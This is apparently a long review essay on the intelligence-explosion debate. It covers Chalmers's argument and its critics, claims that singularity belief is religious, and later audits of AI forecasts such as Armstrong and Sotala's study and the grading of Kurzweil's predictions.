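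Chalmers examined these supporters' arguments as carefully as his critics'. Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable, because the universe must end in a collapse that only artificial intelligence could survive and steer. Chalmers replied that most physicists would question several of the steps, and that even if the steps were right, the AI might not need to be more intelligent than people. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that his "Gödel machines", theoretical programs that rewrite themselves, were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers noted that nobody had come close to putting the theory into practice.

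Commentators in the same group also differ in ways the grouping doesn't show. Chalmers lists Hanson as a mild sceptic, but according to Awret, Hanson accepts all three premises and doubts only that the conclusion is interesting.

Chalmers says that only three of the seven full sceptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, engaged with his premises in detail. Awret is more generous to the others. He reads both Greenfield and Heylighen as rejecting two steps of the emulation argument, and he reports that Igor Aleksander expected diminishing returns in the capacity to design, an objection to the proportionality thesis. The two accounts may differ partly because a critic can reject a premise without discussing Chalmers's reasons for it. Still, Chalmers's count is best taken as his opinion, since an author is not the best judge of whether his critics engaged with him.

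### Brains, bodies and culture

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn all argued that intelligence is more than processing information. In Chalmers's summary, Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, Heylighen that it would lack embodiment, and Nunn that it would lack culture. Greenfield also doubted the emulation argument because neurons keep adapting to new situations. She thought that replacing them one by one with artificial parts was conceivable but unhelpful as a guide to reality.

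Heylighen's *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) argues that intelligence depends on rich, continuous interaction with the outside world, so it cannot arise in a closed system. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technologies that he calls the "Global Brain". This is close to one of Vinge's four routes to the singularity, in which large networks "wake up" together with their users. Chalmers calls Heylighen a wholehearted sceptic, which fits Heylighen's view of self-improving AI but not his view of superhuman intelligence.

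Chalmers answers that the argument works equally well if readers replace "intelligence" with "understanding". If bodies and culture are essential, engineers can give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such an AI impossible, but it is weaker on timing, because a machine that has to learn by handling objects and dealing with people can't do so a million times faster than they respond. Max More had raised the same difficulty in 1998. It challenges the "soon after" in the amplification premise more than the claim that superintelligence will eventually exist.

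Aleksander thought that nobody could design a mind greater than a human one without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain by brute force and develop the theory later by experimenting on the copy, or use machine learning and bypass human psychology. The progress of language models since then strongly supports the second route, because their developers trained them on data without first completing a theory of the mind.

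Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, questioned both arguments for the equivalence premise. He suggested that the brain may be too complex for people to emulate before long, and that evolution may have needed more complexity than people can reproduce. Chalmers relied on his long timescale, which allowed this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its environment. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and not science.

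Shulman and Bostrom found a subtler problem in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders how hard it is to evolve will be living on a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth is weak evidence about how easily it evolves in general. They looked for evidence that avoids this selection effect, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, and concluded that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly unlikely to evolve on a planet like Earth.

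Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to their solution, but he conceded that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role, with emulation as the main support for the equivalence premise. This makes the next step harder, because he had said that emulation is not clearly an extendible method. If people first reach human-level AI by copying a brain, they still need some other way to go beyond it. Chalmers expected emulated brains, perhaps running faster or in large groups, to help find one, which is plausible but is a further assumption.

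### Bringsjord and the limits of computation

Selmer Bringsjord gave a mathematical argument in the symposium. He sorted systems by the problems they can solve. A system at his level M2 can solve whatever an ordinary computer could solve with unlimited time and memory. A system at M3 can solve problems that no ordinary computer can, even with unlimited time and memory, like deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord argued that a system at M2 can never create one at M3, so ordinary AI can never produce superintelligence. He also held that people are at M3 while AI is confined to M2, which would put even human-level AI out of reach. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), he and Alexander Bringsjord also classed belief in the singularity as a kind of faith.

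Chalmers answers the main argument by pointing out that M2 covers a wide range of intelligence. If people are at M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that anyone is near the top. A machine could therefore be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a mouse without being able to solve any problem that is impossible for ordinary computers. This defeats the main argument, because Chalmers defined superintelligence by that distance and not by a class of computation.

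The claim that people are at M3 would be more damaging if true, but Bringsjord did not argue for it in his commentary. Chalmers adds that if human brains solve such problems by natural means, nature must contain processes that go beyond ordinary computation, and engineers might use them too. An M2 machine with robotic hands could even build a device that relied on them, because the mathematical result limits only what a computer can create from its own data.

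### McDermott and the shrinking gains

In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had commented on Chalmers's article before it came out, attacked the amplification premise. Muehlhauser and Salamon reported that the journal printed a faulty draft because of a miscommunication between McDermott and the editors, and they directed readers to a corrected version on McDermott's website.

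McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of improvements can approach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1. If every gain is at least some fixed amount, the total grows without limit. Even if each machine adds only 1/10, the total reaches 1 after ten generations and 10 after a hundred.

Chalmers replied that, by his definition, each later machine in the sequence must exceed its creator's intelligence by at least δ, the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. In McDermott's series δ is 1/2, so a machine that adds 1/4 does not qualify. A sequence that meets the definition cannot level off below superintelligence, provided that enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence.

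Chalmers seems to rule out shrinking gains by definition, but he doesn't beg the question, because he doesn't use the definition as evidence for the premise that each machine in the sequence will produce another. He accepts that critics can still challenge that premise. If gains shrink as McDermott described, the sequence stops after its first member, so the premise is false and McDermott is right to call the argument unsound. Chalmers's answer therefore repairs the logic but gives no reason to expect the gains to stay large.

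The numbers also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. A series of machines might score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on one scale. On a second scale, where each old score s becomes 2 − 1/s, the same machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so their gains are McDermott's 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Neither pattern shows how far the machines have gone beyond people unless the scale matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Chalmers saw this problem in 2010 and restricted his argument to measures that fit ordinary judgments well enough, but nobody in the symposium supplied such a measure.

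McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had misread the role of extendible methods, which he used only to get from human-level AI to AI+. A small improvement is enough for that step. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to invent new methods.

McDermott also gave a more technical version, based on the widely held but unproved view that for some problems a proposed solution is easy to check but no efficient general method will find one. He argued that if this is true, no method can be extendible. Muehlhauser and Salamon answered that McDermott was asking each improved program to efficiently solve every problem of a certain size in such a class. They said an intelligence explosion requires only that programs vastly outperform people, who can't solve all those problems efficiently either. Muehlhauser later said he had sent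 McDermott this answer and McDermott agreed with it, though it did not cover everything in McDermott's paper.

Chalmers had a fallback in case machines are already close to the best possible algorithms. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. To match that, even hundreds of AI+ systems working together would have to think about 158 million times faster than the scientists did. At three million times human speed, in line with Kurzweil's comparison of circuits and neurons, they would need about 53 seconds. That would still be astonishing, but the speedup applies only to thinking. The Manhattan Project also had to build factories and produce plutonium, and faster thought would not have sped up the chemistry.

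Chalmers regarded the proportionality thesis as the key issue and thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it. Thorstad later argued mainly against growth assumptions of this kind in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

The best test of the thesis came from a teacher in the audience when Chalmers spoke at Berkeley. The teacher suggested replacing Good's machine with a "superteacher", a person whom we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is part of teaching, the superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the human brain limits how much any teacher can achieve. Advocates can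 say that machines have no such fixed limit. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish an explosion, and advocates need evidence that designing AI differs from teaching in the ways that matter.

### Too weak, or too strong

Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. People already grow more capable through culture and technology, and average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect). Hanson argued that if these trends simply continued, they should lead to superintelligence within a few centuries, so no special argument about machines that design machines was needed to reach Chalmers's conclusion.

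Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timing. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near as far beyond present humans as humans are beyond mice. He also said that Hanson gave no argument for the enormous acceleration that culture would need to do better.

Hanson did give one. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen, so growth in each new era was roughly 70 to 100 times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to two or three months, and Hanson thought it might begin within a century or so. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third, and they don't show what would cause it. If the cause turned out to be machines that took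 over research, Hanson's forecast would depend on something very like Good's mechanism.

Hanson compared superintelligent machines with descendants, as in his reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, and here he used the comparison to propose that older people protect themselves with enforceable contracts. They could, for example, leave money to younger generations on condition that they kept certain loyalties. Chalmers answered that people might have little to offer such powerful machines, and that the machines might have little reason to respect human law, so developers would still need to give them suitable values. His point about power is convincing. Retirement contracts work because courts and police can enforce them against the young, and Hanson's proposal needs institutions that could do the same to machines far more capable than their staff.

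The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued almost the reverse in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, saying that Chalmers's reasoning proves "both too much and too little". He used Bostrom's simulation argument that advanced civilisations might run so many simulated worlds that simulated minds would greatly outnumber all others. Prinz suggested that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are probably simulations created by superintelligent beings. Those beings would probably destroy us before we could produce a superintelligence that threatened them.

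Chalmers thought that most simulations would be unobserved. Their makers might run millions at once overnight and collect the statistics at the end, so the simulated people would pose little danger. This is not very reassuring, since each simulation would presumably still end when the run finished. Chalmers's better answer was that destruction by our creators would be a defeater. He claims only that superintelligence will come if nothing of the kind prevents it, so Prinz's story, if true, would give people a reason to worry but would not refute the conclusion. Chalmers could say the same about almost any catastrophe, which shows how much the phrase "absent defeaters" leaves out. A reader who wants to know whether superintelligence will arrive needs an estimate of how likely the defeaters are, which Chalmers did not give.

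### A distraction from other dangers

*The mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012) was mostly about Chalmers himself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett read Chalmers's article as a cunning mystery story whose solution was Chalmers's theory of consciousness. Chalmers thought this a misreading, since his view of consciousness played only a marginal role. Dennett's only concrete objection to the argument was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on human beings. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

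Dennett and McDermott also thought the singularity was a bad use of time. Dennett was more worried about people's dependence on the internet, and McDermott about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He wrote that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it. That would still leave thousands to study the internet and millions to work on the environment.

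This is a good defence of a small research field but a less complete answer to Dennett, who feared that the singularity would draw attention away from an existing threat. A popular idea can do that even if only a hundred people study it professionally. But Dennett would need evidence that concern about one technology reduces concern about another. People who worry about AI might just as easily become more alert to the risks of the internet.

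The disagreement continued after the symposium. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend, with some scientific plausibility and a frightening punchline, and named Chalmers among its converts. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) reports that more than 1,200 people came to hear the two philosophers discuss the question in Brooklyn in March 2019.

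## The charge that belief in the singularity is religious

Dennett's comparison of the singularity to an urban legend is a mild form of the common accusation that belief in the singularity is a religion. People who make this accusation often treat three charges as one, though each needs its own evidence.

| Charge | What a critic has to show |
|---|---|
| Believers accept the claim on faith | The best arguments for it do not justify the believers' confidence |
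| The story copies religious accounts of the end of the world | The parallels are detailed, and the religious ideas had a way of reaching the writers |
| The claim serves the people who spread it | They gain from it, and the gain affects what they say |

### Faith by elimination

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make the most systematic case that belief in the singularity rests on faith, in an essay in the 2012 volume that Eden and colleagues edited. They ask what could justify belief in an event that is weighty, unseen and remote in time, and use a Christian miracle such as the Resurrection as their model. They define the singularity as the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people, and think it has the same three features, though they do not call it supernatural.

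To grade the reasons for a belief, they use a scale devised by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A proposition in the middle of the scale is "counterbalanced", which means that a rational person would not bet on it or against it. Above the middle, the grades are probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. Bringsjord and his co-authors then recognise three possible grounds for believing in such an event:

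- Rationalism requires a formally valid argument whose premises are all at least probable.
- Empiricism requires direct perception of the event or being, perhaps with a valid argument built on it.
- Fideism is belief with little or no evidence, so that every argument for the claim has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

Bringsjord and his co-authors argue that because nobody has seen a superintelligent machine, people who believe in the singularity need a valid argument with probable premises. They test the argument that Chalmers developed from Good, in which people create human-level AI, which creates AI that surpasses humans (AI+), which then creates superintelligence (AI++). They accept that the argument is valid and mainly attack its first premise, that people will create human-level AI.

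They say the premise is not certain, because it can be denied without contradiction. Human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer, as Bringsjord also held in his commentary on Chalmers. They say nobody has refuted this possibility beyond reasonable doubt. They also say that nothing observable in 2012 made the premise evident. A sharp toddler was much better at conversation than any computer, and no machine could turn the mathematical description of a simple function into a working program, something beginners on programming courses do.

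Bringsjord and his co-authors turn last to the word "probable". They first point out how little AI had achieved in the two thousand years since Aristotle studied reasoning, but concede that this "isn't much of an argument". They then argue that anyone who knows AI+ will probably arrive must know how it would differ from human intelligence, and report that they searched the advocates' writings for an account of the difference and found none. They do not accept greater speed as the difference. In principle a computer can play perfect chess by working through every possible game, and they would not be very impressed by aliens who did this on faster hardware. They conclude that believers are fideists, though the singularity may still happen.

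Vinge and Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute both replied in print. Vinge thought strict rationalism was of little use outside mathematics, and that people who can neither prove nor test a forecast can still prepare for several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind if some entrepreneurs acted on faith, because without them the world would have fewer failures but also fewer innovations. As for the missing difference, he suggested a program that could pass for a person in conversation and was then run much faster, which he had called "weak superhumanity" in 1993.

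Anissimov attacked the idea that minds go beyond ordinary computation. He wrote that most cognitive scientists think intelligence is a collection of mental routines, and a computer can in principle carry out any of them. He suspected that people who deny this start from a feeling that humans are special and look for arguments afterwards. Bringsjord and his co-authors need only a reasonable doubt, so Anissimov was answering a stronger claim than they had made. But an idea does not create a reasonable doubt merely because nobody has disproved it, just as a juror should not acquit a defendant merely because he might have a secret identical twin.

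Their standard is also too lenient in one way, because a believer could meet it while holding a belief that is more likely false than true. Each of Chalmers's premises is conditional on the previous step, so the probabilities multiply. If each premise is 70 per cent likely, all are "probable", but the chance of reaching superintelligence by this route is only 34 per cent.

The charge is too broad in another way. Chalmers allowed centuries for his conclusion, but Bringsjord and his co-authors considered that range too long and tested his argument against a limit of one century. The charge also does not fit people such as Muehlhauser and Salamon, who made no confident prediction.

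The observations from 2012 are out of date, since language models now converse fluently and write programs far harder than any beginner's exercise. When Vinge first read the essay, he guessed that computers could already compete with people at the programming task. It is now much easier to call human-level AI within a century probable, although the later steps still depend on whether each gain in intelligence leads to another of similar size.

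The complaint about the missing difference has held up better. An astronomer who expects a better telescope may not know what it will show, but can say that it will collect more light. Advocates of an intelligence explosion have never agreed on a similar measure. This is a serious gap in the theory, but a person can have reasons for an imprecise belief.

### Proudfoot and the software afterlife

In the same volume, Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, made the charge of faith against a different belief. Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler predict that people will live for ever as software, and Moravec and Tipler add that future machines will bring back the dead by simulating them. Proudfoot calls this "techno-supernaturalism" and also counts Bostrom among its supporters, though she notes that he is less sure that the person who wakes up as software would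 be the one who died.

The prediction depends on what Kurzweil calls patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information. On this view, a computer file with the same pattern as your brain is you. Proudfoot's main objection is that files can be copied. Suppose Ann dies, and engineers then start two copies of her file, one online and one in a robot near a distant star. According to patternism, each copy is Ann, so the two copies are the same person, in two places at once.

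Moravec accepts that both are Ann at first and says they become different people as their experiences diverge. But if each later person is identical to the copy she developed from, and both copies were Ann, the contradiction returns. Tipler requires only that the old and new patterns be "sufficiently close". Proudfoot answers that a long series of close steps can end far from where it began, so Ann after a thousand years of upgrades would both be and not be Ann. She suggests that advocates could treat identity as a matter of degree, but she finds problems with that too.

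Proudfoot sees evidence of faith in how Kurzweil responds to such problems. Kurzweil concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, even if it acted exactly like him. That contradicts patternism, yet he writes that his personal philosophy "remains based on patternism". Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's description of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding. Kurzweil also says that no objective test can detect consciousness, but he would accept an upload as conscious if it seemed to be.

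Francis Heylighen wrote the printed reply and agreed with much of the essay. He thought it obvious that religion had directly inspired the technological afterlife. But he dismissed the puzzles about copies as "analytic nitpicking" because personal identity is vague in real life. He considered himself the same man he had been forty years earlier because his body and personality had changed gradually. In his view, an upload created decades after his death would lack that continuity, but engineers might preserve the continuity by replacing his body parts one at a time.

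Heylighen's theory avoids the puzzle about two copies in the ordinary case, but only by giving up the resurrection of the dead. He was a fellow sceptic, so nobody used his reply to defend Kurzweil or Moravec.

Proudfoot shows that the promise of immortality goes well beyond the arguments for it. But machines could become superintelligent even if no human being ever survived as software. She similarly says that Kurzweil's forecasts about technology could be broadly right without justifying his forecast that people will become immortal. She ends with a psychological theory that people manage their terror of death by believing in an afterlife and in powerful protectors. In a footnote she adds that this explanation does not falsify the singularity hypothesis.

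### Geraci's parallels

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci has done the most to develop the charge that the singularity story copies religion. In Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, good people suffer in a corrupt world. God is about to defeat evil and establish a new kingdom, where the saved will live for ever in glorified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) finds the same structure in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. They describe minds held back by slow, mortal bodies, a near and inevitable leap in technology, and a new world in cyberspace where people will live for ever as software. He calls this set of beliefs "Apocalyptic AI".

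In *Immanence for Transcendence*, DeLashmutt similarly treats the work of Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil as an eschatology, or doctrine of the last things. Cole-Turner (2012) compares Kurzweil's ideas with popular Christian beliefs about the end times.

A critic also needs to show that the parallels come from religion and not from the technology itself. Geraci's best evidence is a comparison with Japan, which has its own traditions of thinking about robots. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed a ceremony and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. In these traditions robots join the existing world, and people don't have to leave their bodies. An abstract for CenSAMM's 2018 conference *Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse* reports that similar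 apocalyptic ideas were functionally absent from India in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, and that the few movements now combining them with Indian religion are growing as science fiction and the internet spread.

This suggests that culture shapes the story, but two countries are a small sample. Japan was also famous for factory robots, and a machine that welds cars raises the question of superintelligence less directly than a program that reasons.

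The resemblance to religion is also less distinctive than it looks. Stephens (2015) finds in *The Technological Singularity* that the singularity mirrors classical Marxism, in which history leads to a utopia, and often serves as a projection of late capitalism. Any story in which history builds to one great change will look somewhat like the Book of Revelation. The parallel is strongest for Moravec and Kurzweil and much weaker for Good, whose argument doesn't require uploading, resurrection or escape from the body. Even among the writers Geraci studies, the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains instead of abandoning their bodies.

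### A conference in the Garden of Eden

Geraci gave the first day's keynote at the 2018 conference, held on 5 and 6 April in the English town of Bedford. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, explain the choice of town. Bedford was the home of the Panacea Society, a religious community founded in 1919 whose members believed that the original Garden of Eden had been there and waited for Jesus to return. The last member died in 2012. The society's money passed to a charity, which decided in 2015 to set up CenSAMM, a centre for the study of apocalyptic movements. The centre's director, Simon Robinson, put the speakers in a marquee on the society's lawn.

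The journal *Zygon* published four of the contributions in March 2019. The anthropologist Beth Singler, who does fieldwork among transhumanists and singularity groups online and in person, had given the second keynote. She argues that anxiety underlies both the hope that AI will save humanity and the despair of people who expect AI to destroy them. In a separate article, Singler studies communities that are openly atheist, aim to perfect human reason and deride religion, yet return to religious themes and stories.

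Fieldwork is a good way to learn what people in these groups feel, and Singler's work helps explain why the same community can produce both optimists and pessimists. It also shows that people can tell a religious kind of story without believing in God. It cannot show whether their anxiety is misplaced, because they would also be anxious if the danger were real.

Syed Mustafa Ali, also in the symposium, argues that Geraci's account of Apocalyptic AI leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism. Like Geraci's work, this criticism concerns where the ideas came from and whom they affect, and leaves open whether the machines will be built.

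### What a religious origin can show

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis, but radiation that astronomers detected in the 1960s persuaded most of them that the universe had a hot, dense beginning. A reader on LessWrong made this point about the singularity in *Link Charlie Stross Federov's Rapture*, a discussion of its religious ancestry, calling the argument guilt by association with some interesting history. Geraci, who does not claim that religious origins make an idea false, writes that the promises of Apocalyptic AI influence public debate whether or not they are plausible, so people should discuss their religious content openly.

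Eric Steinhart, one of the editors of the 2012 volume, goes further and studies the parallels themselves. Stephens reports that Steinhart traces much of singularity and transhumanist thought to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who expected human intelligence to converge on an "Omega Point" resembling the mind of God. Steinhart has also built on such ideas, arguing that morally perfected posthumans would feel obliged to simulate all lesser civilisations. Proudfoot objects that nobody can know what such beings would feel. Even so, someone who takes Teilhard seriously will not be embarrassed by a link with him. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, likewise holds that the singularity is compatible with religious views but is not itself a religion.

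A religious origin can still affect how much weight other people's belief deserves. Suppose you give the singularity a 20 per cent chance, and you think that 80 out of 100 enthusiasts would believe in it if it were coming and 75 would believe in it even if it were not, because they find the story so attractive. Learning that one of them believes in it should raise your estimate only to about 21 per cent. Crowded Summits and best-selling books are therefore poor evidence. But the calculation does not apply to an argument whose premises you can check yourself, because the writer's wish to live for ever does not affect whether those premises are true.

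Critics should also consider motives on their own side, since AI researchers who had learned to avoid grand predictions had a motive to doubt the singularity.

### Who gains from the story

The best-known recent version of the charge of self-interest comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they argued that the race to build AGI grew out of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism, with roots in the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They think these ideas let companies present a risky project as a service to humanity. They recommend that engineers build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

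The argument about testing is the strongest part, and it would hold even if the history were wrong. The same reply applies to the history as to Geraci's parallels, since a movement's origins do not show whether its forecasts are correct. The bundle also includes people who disagree about the main practical question. Kurzweil welcomes superintelligence, while Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning that it could kill everyone.

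An earlier essay in the magazine Current Affairs criticized prominent people for worrying about future machines while companies already use AI to watch, sort and exploit people. Its example was a book by Stuart Russell that gives algorithmic bias only a handful of its 300 pages. The essay also compared the case for worrying with Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. That comparison fits arguments that rely on a tiny chance, but Bostrom had called the probability "substantial" in 2003. The essay cited Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as an expert who saw little cause for concern. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent people warning about advanced AI.

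Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, apply the charge to the leaders of technology companies. They note that some of those who warn most loudly about AI also invest enormous sums in it. Following the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, they compare them to firefighters who start fires. They suggest that by warning about their own creations, the leaders protect their reputations in case something goes wrong.

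Leroux and Larivée call this a hypothesis, and a motive alone does not prove it. Better evidence would be internal documents in which executives dismissed the dangers they described in public, or a comparison showing that people with a financial stake forecast differently from equally informed people without one. The theory also cannot explain how the idea began, since Good in 1965 and Vinge in 1993 had no AI company to promote.

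One of their examples shows both the use and the limits of looking at motives. In 2022 the head of Nvidia announced that Moore's law was over while he was launching new graphics chips. A few days later, the head of Intel said that it still held while he was presenting new processors. Each statement suited the speaker's company, because Nvidia could offer parallel computing as the alternative and Intel wanted investors to believe that components could still shrink. This is a good reason not to take either man's word for it. But because they contradicted each other, readers can't tell from their motives which of them was right and would have to count transistors to find out.

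### Treder's warning about inevitability

Some of the most useful criticism came from within the movement. In *Singing the Singularity*, Treder (2009), a transhumanist, thought that some break driven by greater intelligence would probably come before the end of the century. But he warned that anyone who calls such an uncertain event inevitable appears to lack rigour and loses credibility on other subjects. He told advocates who hoped to hasten the singularity to notice how much they resembled Christian Millenarians, who expect Christ to return and rule for a thousand years. He worried most that people who expect a superintelligence to end poverty, war and climate change may see little reason to work on those problems now.

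One reader objected that Treder had taken his definition of a "singularitarian" from a text Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and later rejected, and that nobody close to the Singularity Institute assumed the outcome would be good. Another answered that far more people knew the idea from Kurzweil's books than from the institute's forums. A third wrote that if a button could bring about a singularity with a 75 per cent chance of killing everyone, they would already have pressed it, because the world was so unbearable for so many people. This is only one comment, but it shows that at least one reader held the attitude Treder was warning about.

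The first two readers were asking different questions, one about whether an intelligence explosion is likely and the other about how the movement behaves. To judge the likelihood, a critic has to answer the idea's most careful defenders, and only the charge of faith tries to do that. Even if that charge were fully proven, it would show only that belief is premature, and the machines might still arrive. To judge the movement's behavior, a critic should look at what most of its followers believe and who pays its leading advocates, so the religious parallels and the financial interests matter much more there. They are good reasons to ask advocates to declare their interests, invite opponents and make forecasts that can be proved wrong. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is such a forecast, but nobody can check Bostrom's description of a posthuman joy that people today "cannot fathom".

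## Checking the forecasts and the forecasters, 2011 to 2026

Predicted dates are among the few claims in the singularity literature that the passage of time alone can refute. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. From about 2010, researchers, many of them sympathetic to the singularity hypothesis, began to collect such forecasts and ask whether anyone was good at making them.

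### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for its arrival. Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analysed those dates in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year for human-level AI, by which he and Sotala meant a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's. He used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year when a forecaster gave one with even odds. He didn't adjust dates for superintelligence or partial AI, because the list contained about equal numbers of each. Armstrong alone decided how to interpret ambiguous phrases such as "during this century", which could mean a range with its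 midpoint around 2050 or a deadline of 2100.

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor results. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. The arrival of the first human-level AI won't repeat, and most people who forecast it get no feedback during their careers. They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Project managers can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of routine work will take, but nobody could say when someone would have the idea needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Forecasters who argued that AI would come once computers reached a certain speed were treating it as grind, often without showing that no new insight was needed.

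The predicted dates were widely scattered, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Even so, 21 of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others. They called this only weak evidence that forecasters habitually choose that distance, since two thirds of the expert forecasts fell outside the range. A cynic would say that the distance suits forecasters because it is close enough to make their work seem important and too far off for anyone to check before they retire. It should also shrink over time, because if researchers in 1970 knew roughly how much work remained, their successors in 1990 should have been twenty years closer.

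Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable forecasts, rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, could find it because the data were public. In 2016 she reported that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column showing whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than a model or a philosophical argument. They accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by profession, people who specialised in human-level AI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did.

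Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a saying that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. If true, it would support the charge that the singularity is a religion for engineers. Armstrong and Sotala estimated when each of 55 forecasters would die and compared that with the date the forecaster gave for AI. Only 12, or 22 per cent, put AI within five years of their expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, about a sixth would have fallen in that ten-year band, so the data hardly support the saying.

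Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012, and their dates had been set about as far ahead as those of the forecasts still open. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer forecasters might be repeating old errors. But fifteen is a small sample, and it leaves out most long-range forecasts because their dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala advised being much less certain about any date, early or late.

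### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Few forecasters have published as many checkable predictions as Kurzweil. In 2010 he reviewed 147 that he had made for 2009, mostly in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, a score of 86 per cent.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2013 with volunteers. He divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which the volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged about half to be right. In 2020 a larger group graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 in the same way and judged more than half of them plainly false. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) included the book among five case studies and concluded that experts are generally overconfident.

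The gap between 86 per cent and about half shows how much the score depends on the marking. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer, although they would still use keyboards. This is false if marked as one prediction but half right if marked as two, and the correct half, about keyboards, was never in doubt. An examiner must also decide how to mark a prediction that comes true two years late, or one so vague that two fair-minded readers disagree about it. Predictions about the same technology tend to succeed or fail together, so the 172 statements amount to fewer than 172 independent tests.

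A score of one half is also hard to interpret. It would be poor for a list of safe predictions and very good for a list of surprising ones. To tell which kind Kurzweil's list was, someone would need to grade another forecaster's list from 1999 in the same way. The audit is good evidence against Kurzweil's opinion of his own record but weak evidence about the singularity, because a forecaster can be right about portable computers and wrong about machines that redesign themselves.

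### Whom to ask

Another way to avoid relying on a few outspoken individuals is to poll many experts. In 2011, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published one of the first such surveys, *How Long Until Human-Level AI?*, based on responses from 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The median respondent gave even odds that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

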